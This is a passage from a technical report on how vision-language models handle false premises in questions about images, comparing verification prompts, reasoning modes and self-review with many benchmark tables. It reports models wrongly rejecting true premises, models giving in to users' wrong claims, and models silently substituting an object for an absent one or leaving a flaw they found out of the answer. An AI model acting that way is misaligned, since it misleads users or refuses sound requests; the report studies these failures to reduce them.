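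Chain-of-Verification also has a version that answers all the checks in one prompt without seeing the draft. On the list of people, its precision was 0.36, compared with 0.32 for separate prompts. On a harder list task, the figures were 0.21 and 0.22. For images, it is therefore sensible to put all the checks in one call and leave out the user's question and any draft answer, although none of these studies tested this on false premises about images.

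Open questions may also work better than yes/no questions for these checks. On the harder list task, open questions gave a precision of 0.22 and yes/no questions 0.19. Dhuliawala and colleagues also noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim in a yes/no question, whether or not it was correct. "Is there a cat?" repeats the user's word to the model, which "What animal is this?" avoids. However, an open question requires a further step to compare the answer with the premise. If the model writes "Labrador" and the user wrote "dog", a crude comparison would raise a false alarm.

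*R-CoV* (Xie, Tonioni and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to images. For each object in a draft answer, the model gives the coordinates where the object should be. It then describes that area seven times, from a prompt that contains the coordinates but not the object's name. A text model checks whether each description mentions the object. R-CoV rejects the object only if fewer than a tenth of the descriptions mention it, which with seven descriptions means none of them. Woodpecker also turns the claims in a finished answer into questions, but uses other tools to answer them.

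R-CoV raised accuracy on POPE's existence questions from 87.0% to 91.6% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 86.2% to 88.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These results measure how well the checks work, but not whether the whole procedure would catch a question that presupposes a cat the image doesn't show.

### How false alarms add up

Each premise is another chance to dispute something true. If a check wrongly rejects a true premise with probability f, and the errors are independent, then the chance of at least one false alarm on a question with n true premises is:

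P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The question "What breed is the brown dog on the grass?" has four premises: there is a dog, it is brown, there is grass, and the dog is on the grass. If each check wrongly rejects a true premise 5% of the time, the program would dispute 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, of four-premise questions whose premises are all true.

| True premises | 1% per check | 2% per check | 5% per check |
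|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 7.8% | 18.5% |
| 6 | 5.9% | 11.4% | 26.5% |

The errors probably aren't independent, since a model that misreads a blurred photo may fail several checks at once. With four premises and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, the share of questions with at least one false alarm must lie between 5%, if all the errors fall on the same questions, and 20%, if no two errors fall on the same question. If the errors were independent, keeping that share to 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.25% per check.

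In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, 950 have only true premises. If each of those 950 had four premises, the program would wrongly dispute about 176 of the questions. Even if it caught 45 of the 50 false premises, only about one dispute in five would be justified.

An error rate of 5% per check may be optimistic. The accuracy and F1 scores that Xie and colleagues report for POPE imply that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, when asked directly, denied 40 of 150 objects that were in the images (27%) and accepted only 4 of 450 that weren't. By the same calculation, LLaVA-1.5 denied 10 of 150 and accepted 87 of 450. Users may ask about more prominent things than POPE does, which would make the real rates lower. But a model that almost never accepts an absent object may still be a poor premise checker if it denies many that are present.

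R-CoV had opposite effects on the two models, which a single accuracy figure would not show. Qwen2.5-VL-7B denied fewer of the 150 objects present (about 29 to 33, depending on the part of the test) but accepted 14 absent ones instead of 4. LLaVA-1.5 accepted fewer absent objects (21) but denied 17 to 21 present ones instead of 10.

The wording of a check can also affect the answer. *VOPE* (2025) compares the usual "Is there a/an … in the image?" with a stricter question about whether the object is physically depicted. The stricter question generally led to more "no" answers. LLaVA-1.5 answered "no" for many visible objects, while Qwen3-VL was much less affected.

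The most direct evidence on the whole procedure comes from a study of text questions. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, compared several methods on questions with true and false presuppositions. The table gives their results for Gemini-3-Flash on cancer questions, answered without outside documents. A catch is a reply that clearly identifies the false claim, and a false alarm is one that rejects a sound question or mainly casts doubt on it.

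| Method | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 29% | 0% |
| Instruction to look for errors first | 54% | 27% |
| List the premises and check each | 57% | 32% |
| Rewrite as a statement, then list and check | 84% | 42% |

The simple instruction did nearly as well as listing and checking the premises, with slightly fewer false alarms and fewer model calls. When Gemini-3-Flash was given correct lists of the questions' premises, it rejected 93% of the false ones but also 67% of the true ones, so the checking step itself was at fault. On simpler factual questions, it still rejected 26% of the true premises.

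Wang and colleagues labelled 100 real questions to chatbots and found that about 13% had a false presupposition. When they weighted the results by that share, the plain question performed best overall. Checking premises against an image should be easier than checking medical facts, because the image gives the model the evidence. But the failures occurred because models reject premises they can't confirm, and that could happen with images too.

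### Combining the verdicts

The simplest rule is to dispute the question if any check returns "no". This rule catches the most false premises and produces the false-alarm rates in the table above. A builder can make it less strict in several ways.

One way to reduce false alarms is to require a second "no" from a differently worded check before disputing a premise. If the errors were independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per check would fall to 0.25%, and the chance of at least one false alarm across four premises would fall to about 1%. A 90% catch rate would fall to 81%. But the same model may well misread the image the same way twice, so both rates would fall by less. The second check adds little computation, since it runs only when the first returns "no".

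Checking fewer premises also reduces false alarms. In the question about the dog's breed, the grass only helps to identify the dog. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, leaving out both premises about the grass reduces the overall rate from 18.5% to 9.8%. The user may then keep a mistaken belief about where the dog is, which is harmless in a chat about pets but might not be in a description of an accident. The location also matters if the photo shows several dogs, because it helps to identify which one the user means.

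A third option is to combine degrees of support. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, do this when checking the visual claims behind steps in mathematical reasoning. Each claim gets a support score p between 0 and 1, and the overall reliability r is roughly their geometric mean:

r = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

With scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.65 but the geometric mean is about 0.36, so one failed claim lowers the result much more. When reliability is low, the method moves its judgement of a step towards neutral instead of marking the step as wrong. It relies on a trained model to extract facts from the image, and nobody has shown that the rule suits users' questions. A failed claim also lowers the geometric mean less when more claims pass. With five scores of 0.95 and one of 0.05, the mean is 0.58, although the failed claim is just as false.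 A program that uses this score should also keep the individual verdicts, because the reply has to name the premise that failed.

### What to do when the image doesn't settle it

Many checks have no clear answer. The dog's fur may cover its neck, or the object may be too small to make out. Vethiappan and colleagues use three verdicts in their structured prompts. The whole statement is contradicted if any fact conflicts with the image, supported if the image supports every fact, and open in all other cases. The open cases were the hardest for their models, and even the trained selector recognised only 68.2% of them.

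Whether "can't tell" should count as "no" depends on what the check is for. An existence check in *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) returns "unsupported" if the object is blurry, mostly hidden or only probably there, or if the model is unsure. This is a cautious rule for recording which objects are clearly visible, but a model that used it to decide when to contradict a user would wrongly dispute a true claim about a collar whenever the collar was hidden.

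If the model can't tell whether a premise in a user's question is true, it should normally not reject the premise. If the user asks what breed the dog is and mentions a collar that the fur would hide, the model can name the breed without commenting on the collar. If the user asks what colour the hidden collar is, the model should say that it can't see one in the photo, rather than that the dog isn't wearing one. Some of the replies in Kim and colleagues' work make a similar distinction by saying that the system "could not verify" an assumption.

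"The dog" can also fail to identify a dog when the photo shows more than one. Kim and colleagues therefore treat uniqueness as a separate presupposition. If the photo shows two dogs with collars of different colours, the premise that there is a dog is true, but the model should give both colours or ask which dog the user means.

### A prompt for the checks, and its cost

The call that answers the checks could include these instructions:

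> These questions are about one image and may concern the same things, so read them together. Answer each with "yes", "no" or "can't tell". Answer "no" only if the image clearly rules it out, and say what it shows instead. If the image shows something different from what a question describes, answer any questions that depend on it about what the image shows. Answer "can't tell" if the thing could be hidden, too small to make out or outside the picture.

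The last call should briefly correct each premise marked "no", accept each one marked "yes" without comment, and mention one marked "can't tell" only if the answer depends on it.

Suppose again that the image takes 1,000 tokens and the text in each call takes 100. Extracting four premises, checking them in one call and answering with the image then takes about 2,300 input tokens, compared with 1,100 for a plain question. Checking each premise in its own call raises the total to about 5,600, because the program sends the image five times. Separate checks can run at the same time, so both versions take three sequential rounds of calls. Unlike a question-blind description, the checks can't start until the user has asked the question.

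A tester should measure the steps separately as well as together. For the extraction step, the tester can have a person list the premises of a few hundred real questions, then check whether the model's lists omit or invent any. For the checking step, the tester can supply the person's lists with images where every premise is true. The share of "no" verdicts is then the false-alarm rate per check, and the formula above gives a rough estimate of how the chance of a false alarm grows for longer questions.

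## Whether longer reasoning before the answer helps

Many newer models have a reasoning mode that makes them reason before they answer, and some have an effort setting that controls how much reasoning they write. With other models, the builder can add an instruction such as "Think step by step" to the prompt. Neither method tells the model what to reason about. If a user asks about "the cat's collar" and the image shows a dog, the model may use the extra text to identify the mistake or to find whatever best fits the user's description.

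### Reasoning about things that aren't there

In PVFH-Bench, published in October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested models on look-alikes, which are objects that are absent from a photo but easy to confuse with something in it. Qwen3.5-Plus went through 258 everyday photos and chose a visible object and a look-alike for each, such as a newspaper and a magazine. Each photo came with four questions:

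- an existence question about the visible object ("Is the newspaper in the image?")
- an existence question about the look-alike ("Is the magazine in the image?")
- a question about position or size that presupposes the look-alike ("Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half?")
- a similar question that presupposes some other absent object, such as a television

For the two presupposing questions, a correct reply says that the object is missing or declines to choose a position. Average accuracy was 97.4% for visible objects, 77.8% for look-alikes in existence questions, 72.8% for other absent objects and 43.5% for presupposed look-alikes. These averages cover 15 runs: ten models without reasoning, and five of those models again with reasoning. The table shows the percentage accuracy of those five models without and with reasoning.

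| Model | Visible object, existence | Look-alike, existence | Other absent object, presupposed | Look-alike, presupposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.8 → 100.0 | 79.8 → 78.3 | 93.8 → 63.2 | 74.8 → 36.8 |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 97.3 → 96.1 | 82.6 → 82.9 | 82.9 → 77.1 | 68.6 → 52.3 |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | 97.7 → 98.1 | 79.5 → 77.9 | 76.7 → 62.4 | 45.0 → 27.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.7 → 98.1 | 74.0 → 82.9 | 88.4 → 82.2 | 58.1 → 44.2 |
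| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.4 → 96.1 | 80.6 → 84.1 | 81.4 → 87.2 | 58.1 → 40.3 |
| Average | 98.0 → 97.7 | 79.3 → 81.2 | 84.7 → 74.4 | 60.9 → 40.2 |

Reasoning made little difference on questions about whether an object was present, but it lowered every model's accuracy on questions that assumed the presence of an absent object resembling something in the photo. Qwen3.5-Plus also lost about 31 points on questions about other absent objects, so resemblance can't explain all of the harm. Qwen3-VL-8B gained about six points on those questions. The two Qwen3-VL comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning less well than the others because the reasoning version is a separately trained model.

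On average, the reasoning models answered 18.8% of questions wrong when asked whether a look-alike object was in the photo, but 59.8% when the question presupposed that it was. The presupposing wording must therefore have turned a right answer into a wrong one on at least 41% of the photos. More than two thirds of the errors on presupposing questions thus concerned objects that the same model had rejected when asked whether they were there.

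Two printed reasoning traces from Qwen3.5-Plus show how this can happen. In one photo, a person on a bench has a folded newspaper, and the question asks whether "the magazine" is in the upper or lower half. The model first wrote that the paper looked like "a newspaper or a large magazine". It then located the paper, called it "the magazine", and answered that it was in the lower half, so the earlier doubt about the object had no effect on the reply.

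In the other, the licence-plate trace described earlier, the model considered two signs as substitutes for the missing plate. The answer would be "right" based on the "For Rent" sign and "left" based on the "Chapman Court" sign. The model answered "right" without telling the user that it had chosen between them.

The newspaper case seems to be the more typical. Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the errors that reasoning models made about look-alikes they had rejected when asked whether the object was there. Most often, the model had used the real object as evidence for the absent one. Less often, it had assumed that the object was there because the question mentioned it. In 50 pairs of questions, the model's attention to the real object during its reasoning was nearly as strong per token for the presupposing question as for the existence question. So the model was probably still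 using the image, but it used the newspaper to answer a question about a magazine.

Raising reasoning effort from minimal to high did not consistently improve either of the two Seed models, the only ones with an adjustable setting. Questions that presupposed a look-alike remained the hardest throughout. Models also tended to reason longer when a question had a false premise, so users may wait longest for replies to the questions on which reasoning does the most harm.

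The look-alikes make PVFH-Bench harder than most real use. Qwen3.5-Plus picked the most confusable pair it could find in each photo, and calling a newspaper a magazine is a smaller mistake than calling a dog a cat. The benchmark has no matching questions with true premises, such as "Is the newspaper mainly in the upper half or the lower half?", so the results don't show whether reasoning changes how often models wrongly reject a true premise. The existence questions give a small clue, since models denied about 2% of the visible objects with or without reasoning.

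The size of the drop also depends partly on the grading. Qwen3.5-Flash graded the replies, and its grades matched a person's on 95.5% of a sample of 200. A second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, regraded only the runs without reasoning. Its grades reduced Seed-2.0-Lite's score on presupposed look-alikes from 68.6% to 54.3%, close to the 52.3% that the first judge gave the model with reasoning. The two judges' grades differed on replies that corrected the object but still gave a position, such as that of the real object. A reply like "That's a newspaper, and it's in the lower half" corrects the user's mistake and gives useful information, so the stricter judge may have penalised some of the best replies. For the three Qwen models, the judges' scores differed by less than three points, far less than the drop with reasoning.

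### Reasoning when the user insists

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, published in August 2026, users put more direct pressure on models that had first answered correctly. Islam and colleagues used questions about clock faces, pathology images, maths problems with figures, and photos that test for racial stereotypes. The user gave a wrong answer in one of five ways:

- as a bare statement
- as a belief
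- with great conviction
- as an expert
- as something everyone else agrees on

All five models reasoned in every condition, so the study doesn't show whether reasoning helped or hurt. It does show how the timing of the user's claim matters. In the single-turn version, the user gave the wrong answer with the question. In the multi-turn version, the user gave it after the model had answered correctly, and the model's own reasoning and answer were still in its input. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of answers that changed to the user's wrong one, first for a single turn and then for multiple turns, averaged over the five kinds of pressure.

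| Model | All questions | Maths | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.2-Reasoning | 36.9 → 10.8 | 29.8 → 6.6 | 74.3 → 26.5 |
| Mistral-Small-4 | 59.6 → 54.5 | 46.1 → 38.8 | 80.3 → 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 43.4 → 44.0 | 54.8 → 33.1 | 60.7 → 85.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 17.0 → 23.6 | 23.3 → 12.5 | 25.7 → 59.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 → 51.2 | 44.5 → 52.0 | 72.1 → 95.5 |

Grok-4.2-Reasoning gave in less often on both maths and pathology when it had already given the right answer. Three other models gave in less often on maths but more often on pathology, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in more often on both. A builder therefore can't assume that a model will stick to a correct statement it made earlier in the conversation.

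The pathology results probably overstate how much knowledge the models gave up, because only about 53% to 66% of their first answers to these yes/no questions were right. The user was also wrong every time, so Grok may have been better at judging the claims, or it may just have been less likely to change any answer.

Longer reasoning didn't go consistently with either more or less sycophancy. The reasoning and the answer usually failed together, and the rates for the two differed by only 1.4 percentage points on average in the single-turn version. To find out whether the reasoning was driving the answer, Islam and colleagues ran a further experiment:

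1. They took the cases in which a model had adopted the wrong answer under all five kinds of pressure.
2. They removed the reasoning the model had written under pressure and put in the correct reasoning it had written without any.
3. They left the image and the user's wrong claim in place.
4. They had the model write only the final answer.

On the maths problems, the models corrected 79.2% of their 144 sycophantic answers. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and Grok-4.2-Reasoning corrected about 95% of theirs, and GPT-5.4-Mini corrected half. On the pathology images, the models corrected only 31.4% of 102 answers. Islam and colleagues suggest that the reasoning matters more when the model has to derive the answer in several steps. Across both sets, the models corrected 39.6% of answers when the pressure was a bare statement of the wrong answer, compared with 62% to 67% for the other four kinds of pressure.

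The experiment shows that the final answer depends heavily on the reasoning just before it, at least in maths. But the model may have just copied the solution from that reasoning without re-evaluating the user's claim, because correct reasoning on a maths problem normally ends with the solution. The sample is also small, because the 144 answers come from only about 29 combinations of a model and a problem.

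In the multi-turn version, the model also had its own correct reasoning in its input, but unlike in the restored-reasoning experiment, it could reason again after reading the user's claim. The model may have lost some of the correct answers during this new round of reasoning, but the two tests used different sets of cases, so comparing them can't confirm this.

*Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) reports a similar link when the user applies no pressure. When a model's reasoning included details that weren't in the image, most of its answers did too. Answers from a model that didn't reason included such details less often. When the reasoning had no invented details, the answer almost always had none either.

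### Reasoning more without looking more

Extra reasoning helps with some visual tasks and hurts with others. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning on twelve kinds of task. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 6.1% in maths, 4.9% in tasks with several images and 2.9% in science, but lowered them by 4.8% in counting objects and 4.6% in locating things in an image. Checking a user's premise is usually more like counting or locating, because the model mainly has to see what is there.

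Jin and colleagues also divided the reasoning into ten equal parts and recorded where models re-examined the image or their own argument. Models re-examined their argument most often around the middle, and re-examined the image less and less as the reasoning went on. When the researchers hid crucial details behind a mosaic, the models expressed more doubt but still rarely declined to answer. The models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, are old by late-2026 standards.

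*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a model can keep following its own text after the image stops supporting it. When the image was swapped partway through the reasoning and a prompt to check the figure again was added, accuracy for the largest Qwen3-VL reasoning model fell from 88.8% to 34.1%. Reasoning models lost more accuracy than their ordinary counterparts in every model family. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) reports a similar gap, with reasoning models giving the answer that fitted the current image in 35.6% of cases, compared with 53.9% for matched models without long reasoning.

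A model that has written "the cat" in its reasoning faces a conflict between its own text and the image, similar to the one it would face if someone swapped the user's photo during the reply.

The reasoning models don't seem to be worse at reading images. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test of specialist knowledge, finds that the ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL-32B extract visual evidence about equally well. In the cases the researchers examined, errors often came from settling too early on a wrong view of the problem. In one, the reasoning version read the basic structure of a diagram correctly but kept to a mistaken assumption about which logic gate it showed.

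Some results favour reasoning for perceptual questions. In *HalluWorld* (2026), extended thinking lowered the rate of perceptual errors from 2.8% to 1.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.7% to 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. But it raised the rate of errors about cause and effect, from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus. *HalluWorld* attributes the difference to the type of question: careful reading settles a perceptual question, while an open-ended one gives the model room to invent plausible steps. The models were reading a context supplied to them, so the figures may not carry over to photos. Still, the pattern resembles the one in PVFH-Bench, where reasoning helped slightly with questions about whether an object was present.

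### Why some step-by-step prompts still help

The MAD-Bench warning raised catch rates even though it told models to think step by step, perhaps because it also told them to check the question against the image and correct any mistake.

A plain instruction to reason can make a model less likely to address a flaw in the request. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave models about 650 requests with a hidden flaw, such as an object missing from the photo or two facts on a web page that contradict each other. GPT-4o addressed the flaw in 35.4% of its replies. When the prompt asked it to think step by step and put its reasoning and its answer in separate fields, the figure fell to 17.7%, even though the reasoning identified the flaw in 40.9% of cases. The model therefore often found the flaw but left it out of the answer, perhaps because a separate answer field prompts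 it to give only an answer. The gap between reasoning and answer was widest for contradictions, at 37.5 percentage points, and only about five points for missing objects.

Asking about the flaw directly made a much larger difference. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model set to high effort, pointed out missing objects in 28.2% of its replies to ordinary requests. When asked whether the object was present, it answered correctly 96.5% of the time. The correct answer was always "no", so a model that answered "no" to everything would also score well. Qwen2.5-VL-7B may have done that, since it matched o3's 96.5% but detected only 3.3% of the contradictions, for which the correct answer was "yes". o3 detected 75.4% of those, so a tendency to answer "no" doesn't explain its score.

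Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is not Enough*, come closest to separating looking from deciding. They asked questions such as "What color is the car?" about photos with several cars. The false premise here is that there is only one. A correct reply lists the cars or asks which one the user means. The researchers compared four set-ups:

- a plain question
- an instruction to list the possible objects before answering
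- marks on the image that pointed out the objects
- the same marks with an instruction to inspect the objects, judge whether the description fits only one, and then decide how to reply

The table gives the percentage of correct replies on 457 ambiguous questions.

| Model | Plain question | List first | Marks only | Marks, then inspect, judge, decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | 45.1 | 0.7 | 88.8 |
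| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 3.5 | 44.7 | 9.8 | 91.0 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.0 | 37.0 | 5.0 | 87.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.0 | 89.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 |

All models except Gemini still named a single colour in about half of the cases or more after listing the objects. Adding the judging step stopped most of these replies. It also caused almost no false alarms, as every model still scored at least 99% on 330 questions about photos with only one matching object. Few of the studies of prompting report both the errors a prompt prevents and the false alarms it causes.

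The structure doesn't always help. On a second set of photos, Gemini did better with the simple list (71%) than with the full structure (61%). When Dai and colleagues used a similar structure to check statements about spatial relations, it raised Gemini's accuracy by 43 points but left the other models about the same or slightly worse.

Reasoning may help when the model checks whether the premise is true before it starts on the answer, and hurt when it starts by assuming the premise. This hypothesis is inferred from the results and fits the gap between existence and presupposing questions in PVFH-Bench, o3's results on missing objects, and the gain from the judging step. None of these studies tests it by changing only the order of the steps.

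But deciding whether the premise is true isn't enough, because the model in the licence-plate trace did so and still answered. GPT-4o's reasoning also identified many flaws that its answers left out. The hypothesis therefore needs a second condition, that the model's judgment of the premise must determine what kind of reply it gives. The MAD-Bench paragraph and the inspect–judge–decide structure both meet this condition, since the first asks for a correction and the second lets the model list the objects or ask a question.

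That leaves open a simpler explanation, that permission to object accounts for most of the gain whatever the order. The tests of general refusal instructions showed that such permission raises refusal rates on its own. A tester could separate the two explanations by giving the same reasoning model three prompts. The first only permits corrections, the second also requires a premise check before any work on the answer, and the third moves that check to after the model has worked out the answer. If the order matters, the model should catch more false premises with the second prompt than with the third, without disputing more true ones.

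Requiring the model to ask a clarifying question before it answers is a cruder way to interrupt its reasoning. When Yan and colleagues did this, o3 asked about the hidden flaw in 94.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 96.3%. When the question was optional, o3 asked one only 13.8% of the time. But every request in the test was flawed. In ordinary use, the rule would also make users with sound requests answer a question first, which would be unacceptable in most applications.

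### Choosing a reasoning setting

For simple questions about what is visible, such as the colour of a collar, it is better to start with reasoning turned off. This is cheaper and faster, and all five models in PVFH-Bench accepted fewer look-alikes that way. For maths problems, diagrams and comparisons between images, reasoning may help enough to justify keeping it on.

In those cases, the builder can check the premises in a separate call and turn reasoning on only for the answer. Reasoning made little difference to existence questions in PVFH-Bench, so the check can probably do without it. If the extra call costs too much, one prompt can set the order instead:

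> Before working on the answer, decide whether the things the question mentions are in the image. Name what you see, even if the question calls it something else. If something is clearly missing or different, don't look for a substitute to fit the question. Say what is wrong, then answer for what the image shows, if possible. If nothing is clearly wrong, answer normally.

The third sentence of this prompt is meant to stop the model from looking for a substitute for the object the user named, which is how it reached the licence-plate answer. The sentence might also stop the model from helping when the user gets the name of an obvious object slightly wrong, so the prompt also asks for an answer about what the image does show. A tester should include such cases along with the matching cases in which the user's claim is true.

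If the provider makes the reasoning available, the builder should save it with the replies because, like a saved description, it can help explain failures. But if the reasoning calls the animal a cat from the first line, the builder can't tell from it whether the model misread the image or adopted the user's word. Asking an existence question in a new conversation can help show which happened.

A fair comparison also requires that the model not reason when thinking is switched off. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) shows that language models can keep reasoning in the visible reply after the user has switched thinking off. Checking the length and content of a few dozen replies will reveal whether this is happening. The builder should run the comparison on the model the application will use, because none of these studies tests false premises about images with reasoning mode on and off in a model from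 OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

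## Asking the model to check its own draft answer

For the question "What colour is the cat's collar?" about the photo of the dog, a self-check takes up to three calls to the same model:

1. Draft. The model receives the photo and the question and answers "Red."
2. Review. A second call contains the photo, the question and the draft, and asks whether the draft is correct.
3. Revision. If the review returns "no", a third call asks for a new answer. If it returns "yes", the program sends the draft to the user.

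The program can review the new answer too, up to a set number of rounds.

When a model checks its draft answer, it can miss a false premise in the question. Suppose a user asks what color the cat's collar is, but the collar in the image isn't a cat's. The draft answer "Red" describes the collar correctly, so a reviewer that judges only the answer can approve it without making a mistake. The review therefore has to cover the question's assumptions as well as the draft. The error is easier to catch if the draft says "The cat's collar is red", because the draft then contains the false claim.

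The builder can change what the reviewer receives. If the reviewer gets the image and the question but not the draft, it answers the question again, and the program compares the two answers. If it gets only the image and the claim "There is a cat", it checks the question's premise, much as Chain-of-Verification checks facts in text.

The model can review its draft for supporting evidence or for errors. Asking it to look for errors suggests that there are some, and in the text study of cancer questions, that instruction sharply increased false alarms.

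The builder also has to decide whether a review can replace the draft after any "no", or only when the review cites something in the image that contradicts the draft.

### Five ways to word the review

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Rethink*, compared review prompts on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which both wrote and reviewed the answers. Five prompts asked for a direct yes or no, each from a different angle:

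- whether the answer is correct overall
- whether visible evidence supports it
- whether the evidence it would require is in the image, working back from the answer
- whether it fits the question and the whole scene
- whether it contains an error

Other prompts had the model write and answer one to three checking questions before giving its verdict. If the verdict was "no", the model answered again. The table gives the percentage of final answers that were correct.

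| Review | Everyday photos | Science questions | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 79.8 | 52.8 |
| Overall correctness | 47.2 | 81.7 | 55.0 |
| Visual support | 50.8 | 81.9 | 55.7 |
| Working back from the answer | 52.4 | 82.2 | 55.3 |
| Fit with the scene | 52.1 | 81.9 | 57.0 |
| Search for errors | 51.9 | 81.6 | 57.0 |
| One generated question | 51.7 | 81.4 | 53.7 |
| Three generated questions | 50.2 | 80.6 | 51.4 |

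No prompt was best on all three benchmarks. Changing the wording shifted scores by about five points on photos but less than one on science questions. Accuracy fell as the model wrote more checking questions, and with three questions, it did worse on tables than with no review. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the generated questions carry over the model's original uncertainty and distract it from the user's question.

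The sizes of these gains are uncertain. The paper later reports the same 15 direct-prompt scores as results for single-prompt versions of a trained method, so they may not all come from an unmodified model. A conventional self-check, which the paper lists among the prompt-only methods, gives a more cautious estimate of what prompting alone can do, with scores of 47.7%, 81.8% and 55.1%.

On science questions, that conventional self-check was also only slightly better than accepting every first draft. It correctly chose whether to accept or rethink the draft 82.9% of the time, while always accepting would have been right about 80% of the time.

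The trained method, MOTIVE, teaches the model to judge answers from all five angles and averages the results. It averaged 63.1% over five benchmarks, compared with 57.5% for the conventional self-check. MOTIVE changes the model's weights, so a builder can't get that gain from prompts alone.

### LogicCheckGPT's consistency test

LogicCheckGPT, an earlier method introduced in *Logical Closed Loop* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), looks for contradictions between the model's answers instead of asking for a verdict. The model describes an object and then has to say which object fits that description. The method assumes that a model answers such questions consistently about objects that are in the image and inconsistently about objects it has made up.

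Suppose the draft is "The cat's collar is red":

1. GPT-3.5 extracts the objects from the draft, including "cat".
2. The program asks the multimodal model to describe the cat. It replies that the cat is brown, wears a red collar and is sitting on grass.
3. GPT-3.5 turns each attribute into a question that leaves out the cat, such as "Could you tell me all the objects that are brown in the image?"
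4. GPT-3.5 checks whether each reply mentions a cat. The share that do is the closed-loop rate. If all three replies mention only a dog, the rate is 0 out of 3.
5. If the rate is below a threshold, GPT-3.5 removes the object from the draft.

This could leave "The collar is red", which no longer mentions a cat but doesn't tell the user about the mistake. If the draft is just "Red", the first step has no cat to check, so the builder would have to extract objects from the question too.

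Wu and colleagues tested four models on POPE's existence questions. The hardest part of the test had 150 questions about absent objects and 150 about present ones. The models' accuracy and F1 scores on that part imply the following numbers of errors before and after the check.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Absent objects accepted | Present objects denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 50.7 → 82.0 | 147 → 29 | 1 → 25 |
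| MiniGPT-4 | 72.7 → 82.7 | 61 → 10 | 21 → 42 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 83.3 → 90.0 | 40 → 9 | 10 → 21 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.7 → 89.0 | 20 → 4 | 20 → 29 |

Accuracy rose for every model, but every model also denied more objects that were present. That trade-off is good on POPE, where half the questions are about absent objects, but much worse where most premises are true. The thresholds ranged from 0.2 to 0.4 across models, and Wu and colleagues appear to have chosen them using the same benchmark.

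The method requires many model calls, with at least six that include the image to check one object against five attributes. It also covers only objects, so it doesn't catch wrong colours or positions. R-CoV later also withheld the object's name but used coordinates instead of attributes.

The test misses mistakes that the model makes consistently. If the model misidentifies the dog as a cat, it will also identify the brown thing on the grass as a cat, and all its answers will agree.

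### Why the reviewer repeats the mistake

A model reviewing its own draft uses the same encoder and weights that produced the draft, and it is usually given the same misleading question, so whatever caused a mistake in the draft is likely to affect the review too.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on five sets of questions about medical images. Each model judged its own earlier answers in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

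When each of the six models judged wrong answers from all six without knowing their source, its odds of accepting one were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had produced the answer itself, so general leniency wasn't the only cause.

Hiding the draft didn't solve the problem. When a model answered again without seeing its wrong draft, it repeated the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases. The next table compares four kinds of review. Its rates are averages over the five datasets, calculated from the paper's scores, so the first row differs slightly from the 71.0%.

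| Review | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the draft | 84 | 73 |
| Answer again without the draft, then compare | 95 | 90 |
| Write visual findings without the draft, then judge it | 74 | 59 |
| MirageCheck | 62 | 40 |

MirageCheck, Jin and colleagues' own method, works with an unmodified model. The model answers again without the draft, then writes a neutral visual test to distinguish the two answers. For "cat" and "dog", the test might be to describe the shape of the muzzle. In a new call, the model makes that observation without being shown either answer, and in a last call it decides which answer the observation supports.

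The method accepted far fewer wrong answers but also rejected 38% of the right ones, compared with 16% for the ordinary review. Some of its advantage therefore comes from rejecting more answers of both kinds. The model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′ as before, rose only from about 0.4 to 0.6.

The models had at most about 8 billion parameters, and medical images are hard. Five models in a comparison accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on general images than on medical ones. A check on a dog and a cat should therefore go better than these figures suggest.

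Newer models still repeat their errors from one call to the next. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026), GPT-6.1 was asked to find the right place to click in screenshots. Comparing its answers with those from a second GPT-6.1 call caught 17% of its misses. Comparing them with answers from a different, cheaper model caught 61%, but also flagged more clicks overall.

A program can do part of the check when a claim involves a count. If a user mentions "the three dogs", the builder can have the model list the dogs and the program count the entries. Shi and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 to list and count the shapes in 50 crowded artificial scenes. Its list was exact in 20 scenes, but it stated the wrong totals in 19 of those. Having a program do the counting may not help much with ordinary photos, because counting the list made little difference on photos with one kind of object.

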